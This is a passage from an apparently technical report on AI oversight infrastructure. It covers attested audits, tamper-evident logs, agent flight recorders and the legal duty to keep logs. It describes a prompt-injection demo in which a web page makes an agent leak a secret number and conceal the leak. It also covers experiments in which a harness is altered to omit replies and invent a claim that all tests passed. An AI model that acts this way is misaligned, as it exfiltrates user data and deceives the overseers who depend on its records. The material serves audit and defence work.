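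### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use remote attestation in *Attestable Audits* to check whether the model answering a customer is the one that received a published test score. They assume that the developer will not show anyone the model's weights, and that the auditor will share its test questions only with a regulator, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. The machine running the model may also belong to a cloud company that neither side trusts.

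The design has three stages. In each, a TEE starts from a published software image, creates a fresh key pair and attests to both. The other parties check this attestation before sending anything, then encrypt their files so that only the TEE can read them.

1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. The developer uploads the model, and the TEE compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The resulting attestation binds the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed one.
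2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system, and releases one overall result. The attestation binds that result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
3. **Use.** A new TEE fetches the earlier attestations from a public log. The developer loads the model, and the TEE stops if its hash does not match the audited one. A customer then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that binds together the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

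The attestation in the last stage is a working example of the per-output certificate that Ansari found no company offering. A customer who receives a harmful answer could show a regulator that a model with a certain score produced it. The weights and test questions would stay secret, although a user might reconstruct something about the model by sending it many prompts. The published protocols don't protect against replay, so a real service would have to add a nonce or something similar.

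Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which could not use a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors, once with the same number of cores and once on a machine of the same price. They also ran the uncompressed model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU without a TEE.

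| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge test | Summary score (0 to 1) | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

The protection itself slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, judging by the two four-core set-ups. The cost per token was 2.2 times as high mainly because the TEE needed a larger machine and left some of its cores to the host. Not using a GPU made a far bigger difference. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU, and would cost about 48 times as much in the TEE. The paper's summary gives the overhead against a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary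 four-core processor, not the TEE.

An attested score can also be less informative than it looks. The same compressed model scored between 48.6 and 52.6 per cent on the knowledge test, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model generates text. A developer who could repeat the audit and publish only the best result might gain a few points without breaking the protocol's rules. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent, so customers who use it should be wary of relying on the compressed version's score. The first-stage attestation shows that the compressed model was derived from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike.

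### What newer hardware has changed

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version running on protected GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times. They noted that the H100's confidential mode did not then work across several GPUs, so the largest models could not be run this way.

Later prototypes have shown that TEEs can run bigger models at a useful speed. Shiina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, four times the size of the model in Attestable Audits, on a single H100 in confidential mode without having to compress it to 4 bits. Duddu and colleagues tested agents on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. Their system, KNOX, checks each action an agent attempts against a policy, blocks those that break it and records every decision in a form that regulators can verify. The attestations added less than 1 per cent to the running time, but that figure excludes the overhead of the TEE itself,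 so it can't be compared directly with the fivefold estimate.

AI companies have begun to offer the technology as well. Anthropic published a report on the design of such systems with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. When Ansari surveyed the documentation in May 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described a service of this kind. On 25 November, OpenAI announced that it was testing one, called Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted in use, inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", which are meant to keep OpenAI from reading customers' data. To verify which model is answering, a customer would also need the attestation to cover the model's weights.

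### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Since 2024, Apple has run Private Cloud Compute, a service based on remote attestation that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the system must give Apple's staff no special access that would let them bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage, and must prevent attackers from singling out a particular user's data.

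Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple enters the measurements of each release in a public log and publishes the software so that researchers can compare the two. According to a copy of Apple's text on ComputerBase, Apple will publish the software within 90 days of the release entering the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. Researchers may therefore see a release only after people have used it for weeks. Because its measurement is already in the log by then, it would be hard for Apple to publish a cleaner version instead.

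Apple promised to publish finished software images, which researchers can take apart and study. This is harder than reading source code, but it lets them examine the same files the servers run. Apple also supplies research tools and pays for reports of serious flaws. Ordinary users still have to trust Apple in one respect, because it writes the software on their device that checks the attestation.

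At first the service ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, so one company made the hardware, wrote the software and operated the servers. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also use Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists the hardware that the new attestations depend on: NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and a Google security chip called Titan. Users now rely on more companies, but Google, which runs the added data centres, does not write the software that handles their data.

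Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. According to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*, it also keeps a ledger of the Google Cloud machines in the service, to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. A chip maker's certificate would not be enough for this, because it shows that a chip is genuine but not who has the machine.

### Logging what leaves the TEE

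A TEE stops outsiders from reading the data inside it, but the program inside can still send data out. AI agents often need to do this, such as when they search the web, and providers want some information about misuse. Anthropic, for example, requires business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep data for 30 days.

OpenAI has tried to limit what it receives. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting. Shiina and colleagues note that even narrow signals could add up to a larger disclosure over many reviews.

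The CORDE system lets data leave but makes the service record it first. The record contains the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and the user can read it later. One TEE runs the model and the agent, and another keeps the log. When the agent tries to send data out, the first TEE submits a record and releases the data only after receiving confirmation that the log has stored it.

Before sending any data, the user uses remote attestation to check the measurements of both programs and the public key that identifies the log. Without this check on the key, a provider could run two genuine copies of the logging program, write the records to one and show the user the other. To read the log, the user sends a nonce and receives a signed reply giving the number of the latest entry. If that number is 40 and the user can't retrieve every entry from 1 to 40, some records are missing.

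Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an agent that knew a secret reference number. A user told the agent not to share the number and later asked it to look up a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention doing so. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the log contained the outgoing request with the number in it. A second agent then examined the saved conversation inside the TEE and traced the leak to the web page, without revealing the number to the provider.

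CORDE's designers tested it themselves and found that the logging added very little time. On 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify, the average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, an increase of 0.44 per cent. The agent completed the same number of tasks with and without CORDE, though this was only 13 per cent of them. The server that received the agent's requests kept its own count, and all 13,402 requests matched an entry in the log.

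CORDE's guarantee holds only if the program cannot send data without logging it. An automatic checker looks for ways to do this in much of the agent's code, but users have to trust other parts, including the software that runs the model, or rely on someone who has reviewed them. A provider could also log a message encrypted so that only the provider can read it. Shiina and colleagues assume providers will avoid this because the entry would remain in the log as evidence, even if the user did not recognise it at the time.

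## Logs that show when they have been altered

CORDE's users can rely on its log because a TEE runs the program that writes it. Most companies keep their logs in ordinary files and databases, where an administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can change an entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets readers detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them. The techniques are older than modern AI and need no special hardware.

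### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

As before, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the last hash depends on every entry and on their order.

Suppose an agent makes payments of €40, €25 and €60, and each log entry has a hash. In this example, a simple calculation replaces a real hash function. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new payment and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 0, so the first hash is 40. The second is 37, because 10 × 40 + 25 = 425 = 97 × 4 + 37. Later, someone changes the second payment to €95.

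| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 40 | €40 | 40 |
| 2 | €25 | 37 | €95 | 10 |
| 3 | €60 | 42 | €60 | 63 |

If the forger changes only the payment, the stored hash of 37 no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch at entry 2. If the forger also replaces 37 with 10, the third hash is wrong. To hide the change, they have to replace every hash from the altered entry to the end. With this toy rule, they could instead change the third payment to €39, which brings the last hash back to 42. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute entry with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

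### Keeping a summary somewhere else

A forger who replaces all the later hashes produces a log that passes every check. If the log's owner holds the only copy, readers have nothing to compare it with. Signatures don't help when the owner is the forger, because the owner can sign the new version. In the March email case, the agent's log has both signatures and a hash chain, but Zhao notes that nobody outside the operator holds a checkpoint. The operator could therefore rewrite the whole month. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log the operator controls still requires readers to trust the operator.

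A checkpoint is a short signed summary of a log at one moment, such as "three entries, last hash 42". If a client has that line in an old email, a forged log whose last hash is 63 will not match it. The client has to store only that line, which doesn't reveal what the entries contain. A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. An operator that sends one every midnight can still change an entry made at nine in the morning without detection for the next 15 hours.

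Outside timestamps also help establish when a record existed. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, a company sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The authority might backdate a document, perhaps for a bribe. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta proposed using hashes to link each timestamp to earlier ones, so that the service could not later insert a new timestamp among them without breaking the links. Their company, Surety, began publishing a weekly hash in the *New York Times* in 1995. To rewrite its records undetected, Surety would have had to change every library's copy of the newspaper.

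*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log designed to protect against intruders rather than dishonest owners. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can compute the later ones from it. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and cannot forge the morning's entries, but can write anything from noon onwards.

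### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To show that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, the owner may have to supply every later entry, and many of those may be confidential. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries:

- The owner hashes each entry, which gives L1, L2, L3 and L4.
- The owner hashes these in pairs: N12 = H(L1 ‖ L2) and N34 = H(L3 ‖ L4).
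- The owner hashes the results to get the root, H(N12 ‖ N34), and puts the root in the checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. The proof for entry 3 consists of L4 and N12. The reader hashes entry 3 to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, and combines N34 with N12. If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log when the owner made the checkpoint. The reader sees nothing of the other three entries except two hashes.

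Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) reported that a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present in a log of 80 million, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites this result in proposing similar logs for the actions of AI agents.

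A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. If the four-entry log gains two entries, their hashes combine into N56, and the new root is H(old root ‖ N56). The owner supplies N56, and a reader who kept the old root can check that hashing the two together produces the new root. The check fails if the owner has changed any of the first four entries. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21. A reader who visits once a month can confirm that the earlier entries are unchanged without downloading them again.

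### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for its clients. Each log has valid signatures and grows consistently, so neither the regulator nor a client could detect the deception alone. They could discover it by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots also prove that the operator misbehaved, because an honest log has only one root at each size.

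Readers who have never met are unlikely to compare checkpoints, so some systems use witnesses. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. Suppose a log has three witnesses and every reader requires signatures from two of them. To show readers different versions of the log, the operator would need at least one witness to sign both, and an honest witness would refuse. A public blockchain can serve a similar purpose, because everyone who reads it should see the same checkpoints.

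### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of these ideas protects the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain. Browsers accept certificates from many companies, called certificate authorities, and any of them can technically issue one for any domain.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 forged certificates. Someone used a forged certificate for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but told neither browser makers nor the public. The forgery came to light in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Browser makers stopped accepting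 DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

The signatures on the forged certificates were valid, and Google had no way of seeing what DigiNotar had issued in its name. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to solve this problem, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the specification in 2013. It works as follows:

1. The authority submits each new certificate to several public logs, which are Merkle trees run by different organisations.
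2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The website presents these promises with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
4. Anyone can download the logs, and monitoring services alert domain owners to new certificates in their names.

Chrome has required all certificates issued since 30 April 2018 to be recorded in public logs. A forger who wants browsers to accept a certificate therefore has to log it where the owner of the impersonated domain can find it, although logging doesn't prevent the forgery itself.

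Certificate Transparency has exposed serious failures. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without its permission. Symantec said it had issued 23 certificates for testing. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then reported another 164 for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. More problems followed, and Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in 2018.

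However, the method only works if someone checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address Cloudflare uses for a popular internet service. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, partly because its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses.

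Tamper-evident logs also don't show whether an alteration was fraud or an accident. In 2021, one of DigiCert's logs stopped matching its own signed checkpoint because a single bit had flipped, probably from a hardware fault. DigiCert couldn't repair the log without breaking its promise never to change an entry, so it had to retire the log.

### What an audit trail of an AI system records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies tamper-evident logging to the whole life cycle of a language model. Its example is a bank whose assistant answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable loan. The bank needs to know which version of the model answered, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved its release. At many companies, this information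 is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

Their proposed trail puts these records in one chronological log, with common identifiers for each model, dataset and deployment:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Name, version, source, licence, intended uses and who is responsible |
| Adapting and testing it | Versions of the data and code, training settings and test results |
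| Releasing it | Who approved the release, for which users, and any exceptions to normal controls |
| Running it | Prompt templates, tools, safety filters and every change to them |
| Monitoring it | Times and hashes of requests and replies, filter activations, incidents and responses |

The trail records human decisions in the same way as technical events. The entry for an approval includes who gave it, the reasons and the conditions. An auditor can then check whether the approval came before the release, and software could flag any release without one. Ojewale and colleagues emphasise that the trail can establish the order of events but not their causes. The bank would still have to interview staff and study the conversation to find out why the customer got bad advice.

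Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source program that adds an audit trail to common AI tools. It stores events in a single hash-chained file, and a verifier recomputes the chain. They write that this confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but that is only true if the auditor has a recent hash from elsewhere. Otherwise, an owner could cut off the last ten entries, or rewrite the file from the beginning, and the verifier would still accept it. Their wider design makes outside timestamps optional, but these should probably be required.

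### Agent Flight Recorder

An agent may take thousands of actions in a day, so its log needs more detail and has to be quick. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that records eight things about each action:

- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
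- its effects
- the documents and earlier results that the agent relied on
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- the agent, if any, that delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and providers' contracts may forbid storing it. This limits what an investigator can learn about why the agent acted.

The system chains the events and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree. It hashes the tree's root, M_t, together with the previous group's result, R_{t−1}, to get R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}). It posts R_t, but no event data, to a public blockchain. If an operator later deletes a whole group, the next R_t recomputed from the log will not match the posted value.

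Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and measured each version on simulated agents with 10,000 events. They also tampered with the log at ten positions to test what a verifier would detect.

| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Second versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
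| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The added delay of about 48 microseconds and added storage of 512 bytes given in the paper's summary are totals that include the plain log. The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to the plain log. Either delay is tiny compared with a tool call that takes a second. The much longer times in the last two rows are for closing a group, and a real system could do most of that work in the background.

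On its own, the hash chain missed an edit to the last event because no later hash depended on it. It caught the other nine edits because the test left the later hashes unchanged. A forger with the only copy of the log would recompute those hashes, so the 90 per cent detection rate does not show that the chain protects a company against its own administrators. Only the blockchain system detected a second version of the log, because each version is internally consistent.

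At the prices the paper assumes, posting a checkpoint for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An agent that took one action per second would then have up to 100 seconds of unprotected events at any time. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties have agreed on one in advance. They did not compare their system with these alternatives. They think a blockchain is worth using when two organisations have a dispute and haven't already chosen a neutral party.

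They state explicitly that completeness is not a goal, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry in the log.

### Public logs for signed statements

The IETF has generalised Certificate Transparency to cover signed statements of any kind. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the design, known as SCITT. It is meant mainly for statements about software, such as component lists and test results, but it works the same way for an AI developer's claims.

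Suppose a laboratory signs the statement "Model M passed test T" and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published rules. It then adds the statement to a log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. A hospital can check the receipt without contacting the service. If the laboratory later finds a mistake, it registers a correction, and the original stays in the log. If the statement is confidential or too large, the laboratory can register only a hash of it.

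A receipt, like a signature, doesn't show that the model passed, and laboratories can choose not to register some results. The specification advises relying parties to reject statements without a receipt from a service they trust. This gives laboratories some incentive to register favourable results, but none to register failed tests they never intend to show anyone.

The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. As of late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that editors were preparing to publish a companion document on how programs should communicate with a transparency service. The IETF's leadership was due to discuss another, on a receipt format, on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related drafts, about half with "AI" or "agent" in their titles. One of these, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), proposes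 that the operator sign records of its agent's actions and an independent custodian run the log.

Anyone can submit such a draft, so the number of drafts is better evidence of interest than of agreement. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's conversations and tool use, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes another format, which uses a hash chain.

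*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on actions that involve several organisations. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody will refund. Under the proposed design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep separate records with shared identifiers, so that an auditor can find where the request went wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records cannot settle such a dispute for a third party, so the records should be stored separately from the agent.

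*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request made to the IETF in May for a session to form a working group on this subject. The group would have developed a common model for audit records and a way to pass the shared identifiers between services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The individual drafts can continue, but no working group is choosing between them.

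### The legal duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act divides logging duties between the people who build high-risk systems and the people who use them. Article 12 requires automatic logs that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

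Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each duty covers only logs under the organisation's control and lasts at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an employer screens job applicants through a vendor's website, the vendor probably controls most of the logs, whereas an employer that runs the software on its own servers probably controls most of them itself. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

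An amendment in July 2026 postponed all these duties to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. It doesn't require hash chains, signatures or outside checkpoints, so a company might meet it with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. Technical standards could fill the gap. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging now in final draft, sets out general requirements and a common way of describing events. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once they finish it and the European Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.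 ISO/IEC 24970 would need European adoption and a citation to have the same effect.

### Privacy and deletion

A detailed log of an AI system also records a lot about the people who use it. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and, in many cases, to delete it on request. Deleting data seems incompatible with a log that nobody can change without detection. Certificate Transparency has had a smaller version of this problem, because its logs have revealed the names of internal servers that companies would rather have kept private.

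The usual answer is to put only hashes in the log and store the contents elsewhere. The company can then delete the contents without breaking the chain. But a short or predictable entry can still be guessed from its hash. Someone who suspects that an entry is a phone number can hash every possible number and look for a match. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and later delete that value along with the contents.

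Agent Flight Recorder instead encrypts each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. Deletion is harder, because the system derives the event keys in each group from a single group key, and the group keys from a master secret. An operator who erases one event's key can generate it again unless they also destroy or replace the group key and the master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the law. Whether it does may depend on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

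Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging data about events rather than full text where possible, and keeping a separate log of who has read the records. They also warn against using audit trails for surveillance of workers or users.

Deleting personal data from a log also deletes evidence that an auditor may need, such as an email's recipient. Retention periods cause the same problem. A firm that kept its logs of the March emails for exactly six months, the AI Act's minimum, would have deleted the last of them by the end of September. If a client complained in November, no one could determine whether the March claim was true.

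## Records that leave events out or invent them

Suppose an agent sends three emails in March. A person approved the first two but not the third, and the agent leaves the third out of its log. If the agent had sent only the first two, its log would be identical, including the signatures, hashes and checkpoints. An auditor who has only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases on the claim that a person approved every email. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't, so the auditor can only answer "undecidable".

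### What follows if the audited party keeps the only record

Zhao proves this and several related results from a simple model in which the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never yields "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

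Lemma 1 generalises the email example. If two possible histories leave the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. Three corollaries follow from it:

- Corollary 1 concerns coverage. Suppose an action that breaks the policy could always have happened without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule can ever call the claim supported. Even if the claim is true, one can imagine the same history with one more action, which breaks the policy and which the audited party leaves out. The records would be the same, but the claim would be false.
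- Corollary 2 concerns approval. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action with its details, and the independent records do not show this for some action. Again, no sound rule can call the claim supported, because the person may never have given that approval, even if the agent logged one. The same applies if a server recorded the approval but not which attachment it covered.
- Corollary 3 concerns integrity. Under the conditions of Corollary 1, it doesn't help to add signatures, hash chains or outside checkpoints to the audited party's entries. An action that nobody entered in the log changes none of them.

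Zhao's Proposition 1 shows why it takes much less evidence to contradict a claim than to support it. The proposition covers policies that require a grant for every action, as the firm's email policy does. If the records show an action within the claim's scope, and a complete log of grants has none that covers it, then the claim is false in every history that fits those records, whatever else is missing. Supporting the claim requires ruling out emails that appear in no record, usually with an independent record made at a point every email must pass through. Even then, the corollaries only describe what support requires, and a gateway's log is not enough if the agent can send email another way.

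The assumption most likely to fail is that the audited party never invents an action. It is reasonable for Proposition 1, because a firm has little to gain from inventing evidence against itself. But a firm could gain a lot from inventing a safety check or a passed test, and faulty software could record one that never happened.

### Who writes an agent's record

A harness is the software that runs an AI agent and passes on its tool calls. It usually also writes the log of what the agent did. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for independent records in sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing suited to the purpose. The other three kept logs that the harness only adds to, and one of these had a checksum that the harness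 computed itself.

For the survey, AI models read the source code and cited a file and line for each verdict. Models from two companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither found a framework that qualified. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the survey but not these verdicts. The survey also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, which may keep better records. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly reports that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, whereas operating systems can restrict who writes to a log or allow only additions.

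Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would help. They added one to aider, an open-source programming assistant, and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it protects whatever the harness writes, whether or not it is true.

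### Records lost by accident

Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same if a call includes an unrecognised setting. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls and SWE-agent left 37 of them out of its records. The gaps affected 19 of the runs, and each record looked complete. In all, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 that nobody had altered, and all but two came from SWE-agent.

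A crash can also leave events out of a record. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a control service for permission to refund $450. The service allows the refund and the agent pays it, but the service's database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. After a restart, the hash chain is shorter but still verifies, and nothing in it shows that the record of the refund is missing.

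Shaw measured this on Oathpost, a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may go ahead. In each of five runs, Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. The crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but every chain still verified. Shaw found the losses only because the client program had kept its own list of the answers it received.

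By default, Oathpost saves each decision to disk before answering, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw tested this default in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, using 13 kinds of fault such as crashes, network failures and full storage. Every decision that reached a client was in the log. The log also held decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and for 4,548 whose answer came too late for the agent to use. An auditor therefore can't treat an "allow" entry as proof that the action took place.

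If no answer arrives, an agent can refuse to act, or it can go ahead and leave a "gap marker", a note that the action ran without a decision. Oathpost's default is to go ahead, so a customer who wants the stricter guarantee has to ask for it. Saving every decision first also limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could sustain about 58 decisions per second.

Other tools prioritize speed. Shaw notes that Open Policy Agent, which Oathpost uses to evaluate its rules, keeps its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. Oathpost, like Agent Flight Recorder, also can't record calls that bypass it, so Shaw assumes that every tool call goes through the control service.

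### Whether readers notice a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could still notice that something is wrong. They had five harnesses each carry out fourteen programming tasks twice, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, which produced 140 records. Eight tasks recreated faults behind real incidents, using made-up data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems.

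The team then made altered copies of 115 of these records, removing one entry from 46, rewriting one in 28 and adding an invented one to 41. They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged copies without seeing the other version. Three people judged each copy, and the majority view counted.

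| Reader | Noticed missing entries | Noticed rewritten entries | Noticed invented entries | Noticed overall | False alarms on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 39% | 66% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 79% | 93% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 46% | 80% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 35% | 25% | 46% | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's high score is misleading because it also flagged many honest records as altered. If 100 out of 1,000 records were false, Gemini would flag 85 of them at these rates, along with about 375 honest ones. Claude would flag about 49 false records and 47 honest ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong.

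With a record, the models named the fault in the code in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. Gemini put the share of its cited passages that did so at 96 per cent, while a mechanical check put it at 41 per cent. The figures were 94 and 48 per cent for DeepSeek, and 87 and 69 per cent for Claude. An auditor who uses a model to review logs should probably not rely on its account of how well supported its findings are.

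Dai and colleagues also showed Claude and DeepSeek the false records from aider, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither could really tell the difference. Both doubted the invented statement about passing tests more often, Claude every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14, probably because the records contained no output from those tests.

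More capable models may well get better at spotting invented text. But if an omission leaves a record that an honest run could also have produced, Lemma 1 applies to every reader, however capable.

### Comparing two records

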